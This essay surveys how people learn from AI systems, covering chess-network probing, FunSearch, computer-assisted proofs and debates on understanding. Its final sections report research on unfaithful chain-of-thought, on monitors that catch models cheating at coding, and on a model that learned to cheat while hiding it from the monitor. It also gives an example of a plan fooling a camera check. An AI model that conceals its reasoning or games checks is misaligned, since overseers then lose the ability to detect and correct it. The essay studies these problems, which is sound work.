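All three rules are correct, so the harm didn't come from a mistake in them. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. The first rule saves no effort. The second replaces imagining the opponent's replies with counting pairs. The third has seven clauses when written out, and participants seem to have remembered only parts of it. When they described their strategies for these positions, nobody gave a complete account.

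This explanation is plausible, but it needs a test on new people, because the researchers based their estimate of how many clauses people can handle on the same participants whose results they wanted to explain. A student group was too small to help, since only nine students were left for the comparison of scores, and two of those had no explanations.

If long rules do harm because people have to learn them all at once, teaching them in parts might help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) studied the order of lessons, such as learning to merge two lists before learning to sort. It reports that people improved their problem-solving strategies after studying explanations based on machine-learned rules.

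Writing such explanations still takes expert effort in every new field. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether language models could write them. It concluded that the models' explanations are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask about next.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

MIPlain outputs rules that people can read. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, has learned chess well enough to beat the best humans and earlier programs, but its knowledge is in the numerical weights of a neural network. The network learned only from games against itself. For any position, it gives each move a probability and estimates the result of the game, and a search uses both.

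To find out whether this network contains anything like human chess knowledge, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes. A probe is a simple predictor that they trained on the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a position. For example, an ordinary program can determine whether a player still has both bishops. The researchers recorded this answer for up to 100,000 positions from human games, along with the activations z of one layer. They then looked for weights w and a constant b such that

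w·z + b

predicts the answer, and tested the prediction on 30,000 other positions. They did the same for many concepts, for every layer, and for versions of the network saved during a million steps of training.

A probe might succeed because the concept is obvious from the board, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. These comparison probes often did badly. For many concepts, the probes on the trained network improved sharply after about 32,000 steps of the network's training. Their accuracy typically rose through the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

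Concepts appeared in the network in an order that makes sense to a chess player. The researchers predicted its evaluation of a position using only the difference in the number of each type of piece, and after 128,000 training steps the best weights were close to the piece values in beginners' books. King safety and mobility started to matter later than the value of the pieces. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who took part in the study, compared games between saved versions of the network before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat its predecessor because its play took account of the value of the pieces, and that the next version won mainly because its play took account of king safety.

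But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, calculates a quantity called imbalance. A probe can recover imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the network's outputs, and imbalance has almost no influence on AlphaZero's evaluation.

Also, not all of the network's preferences are lessons about chess. In one common opening, Black can choose between two replies that experts now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the first reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two gave the second a much higher probability. Someone who had studied only one of the networks might have concluded that one reply was better than the other.

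The probes also worked less well for the network's later layers, where many patterns remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with only 50 to 65 per cent for deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain chess knowledge that people lack, or they may just convert the results of earlier layers into a choice of move.

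### How Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't know. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because the stronger version may be using something there that it learned late in training.

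AlphaZero's search compares different ways the game might continue. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations after each move. They then looked for a list of numbers v, a concept vector, for which

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in a rejected one. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 3, 1 and 2 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 4 in the rejected line. The vector (1, 0, 0) would then give 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the other. The method favours vectors made up mostly of zeros, so that each captures as little as possible beyond what distinguishes the two lines. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

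Most vectors that meet this condition are of no use to a chess player. They may represent a familiar idea or apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters:

- **Can another network learn it?** They collected other positions in which the same vector fits AlphaZero's choice. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of these and tested it on the rest. The earlier version had to be one that seldom chose the right moves before this training. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
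- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

About 17 of a thousand candidates would pass both filters. Passing the second one doesn't guarantee that an idea is new, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games.

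### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were among the world's strongest players, and all had held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

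| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster who tried it chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the weakness created by the pawn's advance, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the last four.

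All four players improved, but four is a small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If each of the ten that changed had been equally likely to improve or worsen, at least eight would have improved about 5 per cent of the time. The player who had solved nothing gained the most, and some of that gain may be due to bad luck in the first round.

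The grandmasters may have learned from AlphaZero's solutions only to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this possible, but argue that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help show whether the grandmasters learned something more specific. Without such a group, the study does not meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to do better than they would from examples alone.

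It also isn't clear what the grandmasters learned, if they learned anything. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly what the two puzzles above have in common. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that researchers may be able to locate a pattern inside a language model and measure its effects without being able to express what it represents. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can sometimes start to use such a pattern before anyone can describe it, as chess students often do when they work through puzzles on one theme.

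### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero's search explicitly generates future moves, but its network may also take them into account when it assesses a position. McGrath and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained a probe to predict Stockfish's score. In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's chances, Black's queen was about to be captured as part of an exchange. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for the capture because its search always follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network's assessment has to account for it.

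In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They ran its network without search on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered puzzle into the original and measured how much this reduced the probability of the right move. The effect was unusually large for squares that mattered only for later moves in the solution. A probe could also predict the network's best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. But they chose puzzles that the network could solve and in which it found a single best line, so the figure doesn't apply to chess positions in general.

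Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025 and found signs that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evaluate more than one line of play. How many moves ahead depends heavily on the position. The same year, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Its activations contained plans for where to push the boxes, and when the researchers altered these plans, the network's moves changed accordingly.

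These studies help to explain how a network chooses its moves. They also suggest that a player should ask for the continuation as well as the move, because the move alone teaches very little if the network prefers it for what happens several turns later. Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters whole continuations.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Some search programs produce other programs, which people can read. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one called FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, and published it in 2023. Moradifam (2026) explains in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that FunSearch combines a language model with an evolutionary algorithm and an automatic evaluator. Its best-known result concerns cap sets.

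A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For example, the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set. Three of them can't have three different values in any coordinate, so they could form a line only if they agreed in every coordinate, which would make them the same point. This set has 2ⁿ points, or 256 when n = 8.

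People wrote most of the program that builds the sets. It goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch had to find only the function that assigns the priorities:

1. The system picks some of the best functions found so far and shows them to the language model.
2. The language model writes a new function in the same style.
3. The evaluator runs the program with this function and counts the points in the resulting set.
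4. If the function runs properly, the system stores it with its score, and the loop starts again.

A function that ranks points with no 2 in their coordinates first produces the easy set of 256 points. FunSearch found a function that produces a set of 512 in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A short program can check this result without any trust in the language model. Any two points lie on exactly one line, so the program goes through all 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third point on each line is not in the set.

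### How researchers used a symmetry in the code

The researchers also used FunSearch to look for admissible sets, which are collections of points that mathematicians can use to build large cap sets in very high dimensions. When they read one of the successful functions, they noticed that it treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the three values within a group did not change the priority.

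The researchers had not asked for this symmetry, but they then required it, so FunSearch had to include or exclude each family of points as a whole. There are 3¹² = 531,441 points with twelve coordinates. The 27 possible settings of each group of three coordinates fall into 11 families, so the points fall into only 11⁴ = 14,641 families. The smaller search space allowed FunSearch to work on problems with more coordinates, where it found larger admissible sets. The researchers used these to show that for large n there are cap sets of about 2.2202ⁿ points, up from the previous best of 2.2180ⁿ.

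People found a symmetry in one of the search's answers, guessed that it would hold in larger cases, and used it to get results that the original search had not reached. The symmetry would have been much harder to spot in a bare list of points.

### When a readable output explains why it works

By reading a FunSearch program, people can learn how it builds a set, but not necessarily why the set is so large. The set never contains a line because the human-written part of the program rejects any point that would complete one. This holds for any priority function, so it doesn't explain why this one produces 512 points. The researchers learned more by analysing the code and working out a direct construction of the 512 points by hand, though this doesn't show whether a larger set exists.

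Another FunSearch program is easier to understand. In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule does this only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually chooses a bin that will have more space left. This description makes it easy to see why FunSearch's rule does better, since the standard rule leaves many small gaps that nothing will ever fill. Readers can also predict when the advantage should disappear, such as when many tiny items are still to come.

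A readable output explains a result when people can connect its parts to the result in this way. Short rules make this easier, but the Island Game shows that even a correct rule in plain English may be too long to use. The symmetry in the admissible sets can be stated briefly and helps researchers decide where to look, but it's only a regularity and doesn't explain why such good sets are symmetric.

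People can also learn from a system whose output they can't read. Moradifam describes how machine learning revealed an unexpected connection between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. In work published in 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, together with mathematicians, trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a knot's geometry. They then measured which inputs affected its predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity and conjectured a formula relating it to the signature. Their first conjecture was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version without using the network.

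## What understanding adds to a verified result

When the checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, few people, if any, could explain why the hypothesis is true. Philosophers and mathematicians had argued for half a century about whether people in this position know the result. The dispute began with the four colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in 1976 with a computation too long for anyone to follow.

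### Why four colours are enough

Their strategy goes back to a proof that the barrister Alfred Kempe published in 1879, which turned out to be incomplete. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, and tried to show that no such country can occur in the smallest five-colour map. If he had succeeded, he would have proved that no map needs five colours.

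Suppose a country has four neighbours. If we shrink it to a point, four colours are enough for the rest of the map. When we restore it, if its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Otherwise they are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. We start from the red neighbour and collect every country we can reach by passing only through red and blue countries. If this chain leaves out the blue neighbour, we swap red and blue throughout the chain, which turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the country in the middle. If the chain includes the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts from the green neighbour frees green. Either way, four colours are enough for the whole map, which is a contradiction.

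For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once, and these can interfere with each other. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890.

Appel and Haken needed a list of arrangements of countries that was unavoidable (every map contains at least one) and whose members were all reducible (none could appear in a smallest map that needs five colours). They built such lists with a method Heesch introduced, which gives each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k.

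Suppose that a map has C countries (counting the surrounding sea), B borders and M points where three countries meet. Euler's formula states that C − B + M = 2. Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each point, so 3M = 2B. Each border also separates two countries, so the numbers of neighbours add up to 2B. The total charge is therefore

6C − 2B = 6(C − B + M) = 12.

Moving charge from one country to another doesn't change the total, which is positive, so some country always ends up with a positive charge. Suppose every country has at least five neighbours, and each country with exactly five gives a charge of 1/5 to each neighbour that has seven or more.

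- A country with five neighbours starts at 1. It keeps some charge only if one of its neighbours has five or six neighbours.
- A country with six starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1. It becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and two of those must then be adjacent.
- A country with eight or more can't receive enough to become positive.

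Every such map therefore contains a country with five neighbours next to another that has five or six. These two arrangements form an unavoidable list, but neither is reducible, so the list proves nothing about colours. Appel and Haken kept changing the rules for moving charge until every arrangement on the resulting list was reducible. The final proof used 1,482 arrangements.

### What the computer contributed

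In 1975, the program that moved charge surprised Appel and Haken. They wrote that it had become superior to them in some intellectual parts of the task as well as the mechanical ones. But they abandoned it later that year because each further improvement would have required a major rewrite. They worked out the final rules by hand, which took about 500 changes and an analysis of some 10,000 neighbourhoods. In the finished proof, the computer only tested whether arrangements were reducible, by working through the colourings of the ring of countries around each one. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even if we ignore which colour is which.

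The part nobody could follow was therefore long and repetitive, but its method was well understood. The referees checked the rules for moving charge from the complete notes, which a person can do in a couple of months. They checked the reducible arrangements with an independent program. Gamburd (2026) recalls in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Haken told a congress in Helsinki in 1978 that the computer could print the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, and asked who wanted to see it.

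In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a similar proof with only 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, with help from Benjamin Werner, turned this version into a formal proof in Coq, completed in 2005. He proved in Coq that his program for testing arrangements was correct and then ran it there, so anyone who trusts Coq's kernel no longer needs to trust a separate program. But the formal proof still goes through hundreds of cases, and it gives no short reason why four colours are enough.

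### Tymoczko's argument

A surveyable proof is one that a competent person can read through and check as a whole. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had accepted the four colour theorem without such a proof, and that this changed what "proof" means. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Mathematicians know that the four colour theorem is true.
2. Nobody has surveyed a complete proof of it, because part of the argument exists only as a computer run.
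3. People trust the result of the run because they have evidence that the program and the machine are reliable.
4. This evidence comes from experience, like the evidence for the result of an experiment.
5. Knowledge of the theorem therefore rests partly on experience.

Knowledge is a priori if its justification doesn't rest on experience, and philosophers had long treated mathematical proof as the clearest source of it. Tymoczko concluded that we can accept the four-color theorem only if we change our idea of a proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He thought that citing a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

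Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability was never part of what makes something a proof. People need to survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but an argument too long for anyone to read could still be one. On this view, Appel and Haken changed how mathematicians check proofs but did not change the concept of proof.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, agreed that the theorem rests partly on experience but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions follow the method, that the person or computer carrying them out makes no mistake, and that the reported answer is the one obtained. Ordinary proofs are full of calculations that require these same assumptions, even when done by hand.

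Tyler Burge challenged the last step in 1998. He argued that we may accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless we have reason to doubt it, and that a computer can pass on the results of reasoning in this way. On his view, experience gives us access to the justification for a theorem without becoming part of it, just as eyesight lets us read a proof in a book without being part of the justification. Swart (1980) also held that mathematical truths are a priori however people reach them, but he proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

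Detlefsen and Luker's reply is the most useful in practice, because people can test each of their four assumptions. Gonthier, for example, proved that his program follows its method. Running several separately written checkers on the same proof tests whether one program has made a mistake. If a theorem counts as known after a few referees have read its proof, a theorem checked in either of these ways should count too.

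None of these replies explains why a theorem holds. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, illustrates the difference with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. We can add them one at a time to get 5,050, or we can write the list forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the hundred columns then adds up to 101, and halving the total of 10,100 gives 5,050. Both methods establish the answer, but only the second shows why it is correct, and the same reasoning works for a list of any length.

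### The Kepler conjecture

People understood the strategy of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture for years before they could be sure that the proof was right. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges does, which is π/√18, or about 74 per cent. Hales announced the proof in 1998, combining hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and could not certify it as a whole. They reported being 99 per cent certain, and the journal published the proof in 2005.

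Hales had meanwhile started the Flyspeck project to have computers check everything, including the calculations. He and about twenty colleagues finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. He reorganised the proof to prepare for this, which also led to a clearer written version. But Hales could already explain his strategy to other mathematicians in 1998. The formal check removed the doubt about whether the many calculations were all correct, which explaining the strategy could not do.

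### Is a correct proof enough?

The mathematician William Thurston thought people quarrelled over the four colour theorem because they wanted to understand its proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought doubts about its truth had little to do with the quarrel. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) quote him in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* to support a stronger thesis, that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and they say it has epistemic value if it serves the purposes for which mathematicians want proofs.

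Correctness alone isn't enough, because a program can correctly prove any number of statements that nobody has reason to care about. Even a correct proof of an interesting statement may not help people understand the structures it concerns.

The claim that correctness isn't necessary is harder to defend, since nobody counts an incorrect argument as a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson support it with mistakes that led to new mathematics. Henri Poincaré claimed that a certain algebraic test is enough to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. He then found a space that passes the test without being a sphere, and this led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied mathematicians for a century and led to work that earned several Fields Medals. Weatherall and Wolfson don't offer an accepted proof that can't be formalised in existing systems. If mathematicians found one, they say, logicians would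 look for a new formal system to fit it.

The philosopher Jeremy Avigad defends the view Weatherall and Wolfson oppose, that an ordinary proof justifies a theorem if people could, with enough work, turn it into a formal derivation. He also values understanding, and Weatherall and Wolfson concede that some versions of his view may be compatible with theirs. They also agree with him that a mistaken proof doesn't justify its conclusion. Their examples therefore show that mistakes can be valuable, but leave open whether people know a result they have checked and don't understand.

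Weatherall and Wolfson make a more controversial claim about AI, that even a machine proof that reads exactly like a mathematician's contributes to mathematics only through the thinking it prompts in its readers. This undervalues a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and a sound check of a proof would remove that condition from all of them, even if no one had read the proof.

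### Certificates and authority

Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which lets someone see why a statement holds, from a certificate, which makes it certain without showing why. He worries about statements that are certifiably true but too hard for anyone to understand, which he calls "revealed". People would accept them on the authority of the proof checker and the company that owns the prover. He compares the people who can question the prover and interpret its answers to a clergy.

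Mathematicians already use many theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Gamburd replies that this trust is like a promissory note, because anyone with the right training can read the proof. A proof too tangled for a person to understand in a lifetime would be a note nobody could cash. He doesn't put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in this category, since people can presumably still read it.

The difference between an unread proof and an unreadable one matters, but the comparison with a clergy goes too far. Believers could not test a revelation, whereas dozens of people recompiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and checked it using checkers from outside the company whose model had found it. Outsiders depend more on experts to judge whether the formal statement means what it should, but people can make that judgement by understanding the statement alone, without understanding the 17 million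 lines of proof.

### When solutions stop being evidence of insight

In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes a failure much like those of Krcah's jumping creatures and Lenat's worth scores. Solving open problems is only a proxy for what mathematicians want in the long run. While proofs were scarce, it was a good proxy because problems were hard to solve without gaining insight, so the field could reward solutions. AI systems can now produce many solutions without giving anyone that insight. According to The Indian Express, Tao said in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026 that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harms mathematics.

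The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that he had suggested another measure earlier that year: whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. This is a demanding test, because a questioner can ask what happens if an assumption changes, and the speaker can't answer by reading out the proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises the related point that people who look for a proof by hand gain expertise, notice new questions and record instructive dead ends, while an efficient machine proof may provide none of this.

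Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, says that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their solutions may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often full of elaborate calculations and needless complications. He contrasts this with Maryna Viazovska's solution to the problem of packing balls in eight dimensions, which he had tried to solve for years. Her proof opened up several lines of research to which he could contribute. Mathematicians and an AI system completed a formal check of her work only in February 2026, about ten years after she announced it, and others had been using her ideas long before then.

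Timothy Gowers, whom Gamburd quotes, observed in August 2026 that the machines' successes had mostly been counterexamples. The systems found these by drawing on wide knowledge and trying approaches that people would think unpromising. Gowers proposed looking out for proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight. He wrote this shortly before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements. Passing a kernel's check would not be enough for either result to meet his test, because the kernel does not assess whether a method is natural.

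Peter Sarnak of Princeton suggested a harder test: asking a prover, given no outside data or theory, whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. The known proof depends on large theories that mathematicians built over decades, so Sarnak expects the prover to fail. If it succeeded without such theories, he writes, people would know that important statements are true without understanding why, and would have to rethink what mathematics is.

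### Will understanding follow?

Some mathematicians expect people to understand machine proofs later, perhaps with the help of machines. Tao has suggested libraries of rough machine proofs that people could refine. Weatherall and Wolfson, prompted by Gowers, consider an AI system that writes textbooks, gives lectures and answers questions about its own theorems. They accept that such a system could help as a good teacher does.

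People worked through EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture within two years, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo explained LEO-II's contradiction within three. But fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, the four colour theorem still has no accepted proof that a person can check without a computer. Appel and Haken thought there might be no such proof. The same may be true of other theorems, because a short statement doesn't guarantee a short proof.

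People also have to want to do this work. Cohn says mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they understand it better than its discoverer. Park proposes funded posts at mathematical institutes for people who would reconstruct and simplify important machine proofs, producing explanations instead of publications. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, fears mathematicians who rely on AI will lose direct experience of understanding. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Stanford meeting that people may soon be able to outsource thinking but will still have to understand for themselves.

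### Trusting an output that has no certificate

A certificate supports only the output it comes with. If every answer comes with one, people can use even a very unreliable system, because the checker will reject the bad answers. But no certificate can show that an economic policy will work or that a new drug will have no harmful side effects in the next twenty years. When an output can't be fully certified, people can still certify parts of it, for example that a timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. Park points out that after a bridge collapses, people ask what the model behind the certificate left out, not whether the certificate was valid.

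Without a certificate, people can rely on the system's record, which is good evidence as long as new cases resemble the old ones. KataGo had an excellent record until it met an opponent that sought out unusual positions. An explanation can identify cases where the record is no longer good evidence, even if no one has tested them, as with FunSearch's packing rule. Wiener's warning about time also applies to explanations, which can't help people decide whether to approve a plan they have already carried out.

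### A model's own account of its reasoning

The most convenient explanation of a language model's answer is the one the model writes. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a written line of reasoning, before they answer. This text is part of the computation because the model uses it as input for the words that follow, but it may leave out things that affected the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

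Another Anthropic study that year traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which is correct but differs from the method it had used.

Other results are more encouraging. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a model learning to write software. The second model caught about 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at the evaluation organisation METR found the same year that models' reasoning revealed much more when the task was too hard to do without writing down intermediate steps.

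These findings are consistent, because a model can use a simple hint without writing about it but needs the text as working memory for a long calculation. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that the model used the steps it wrote down than that nothing else influenced its answer. Training can also make this evidence less reliable. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

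The models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. But the general problem remains. For example, OpenAI's systems produced both a written proof and a Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result, and the two reach the same conclusion by partly different steps. Pierucci and colleagues describe recent work that identifies the patterns of activity in a model that make particular words more likely later. These patterns are only part of the model's internal activity, and the rest can affect its behaviour without appearing in what it writes.

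### Explanations that a computer could use

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for explanations in the network itself. Its researchers don't require these explanations to be readable by a person, as long as a computer can use them to predict when the network will behave differently.

Researchers often use the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. People judge its plans by whether a camera will still show the diamond afterwards. During training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is still there. A new plan might produce the same image by placing a photograph in front of the lens. The camera test can't distinguish this plan from one that protects the diamond, and the system's written account might not mention the photograph. The researchers therefore want to explain why the image looked right in training and then check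 whether the same explanation covers each new plan. If it doesn't, people should investigate before they carry out the plan. This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't require anyone to anticipate the photograph.

A full proof of how a large network behaves is probably out of reach, so in 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a weaker standard, the heuristic argument. Someone making such an argument presumes that quantities are independent, and revises the estimate when a connection is pointed out. Suppose that part of a network outputs "true" exactly when x and y are both true, and that each is true for half of inputs. If x and y are independent, the output is true for a quarter of inputs. If someone points out that y is always the opposite of x, the estimate falls to zero. Unlike a proof, such an estimate may be wrong, because it may miss connections that nobody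 has noticed.

One use for these arguments is to estimate the risk of rare failures. If a system does something disastrous for one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested two kinds of method for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in small language models with up to four layers. Both did better than random sampling, but the methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, which are closer to an explanation, did worse than those that searched for inputs likely to produce the output.

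In the same year, Jason Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding helps with an actual proof. They trained small networks to find the largest of several numbers, then proved guarantees about how often the networks are right. For four numbers from 0 to 63, running a network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A much shorter proof has to use an account of how the network finds the largest number. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding, and that a more accurate account gave a stronger guarantee. But each account left small errors unexplained, and these added up and weakened the guarantees, even though the networks had only one layer.
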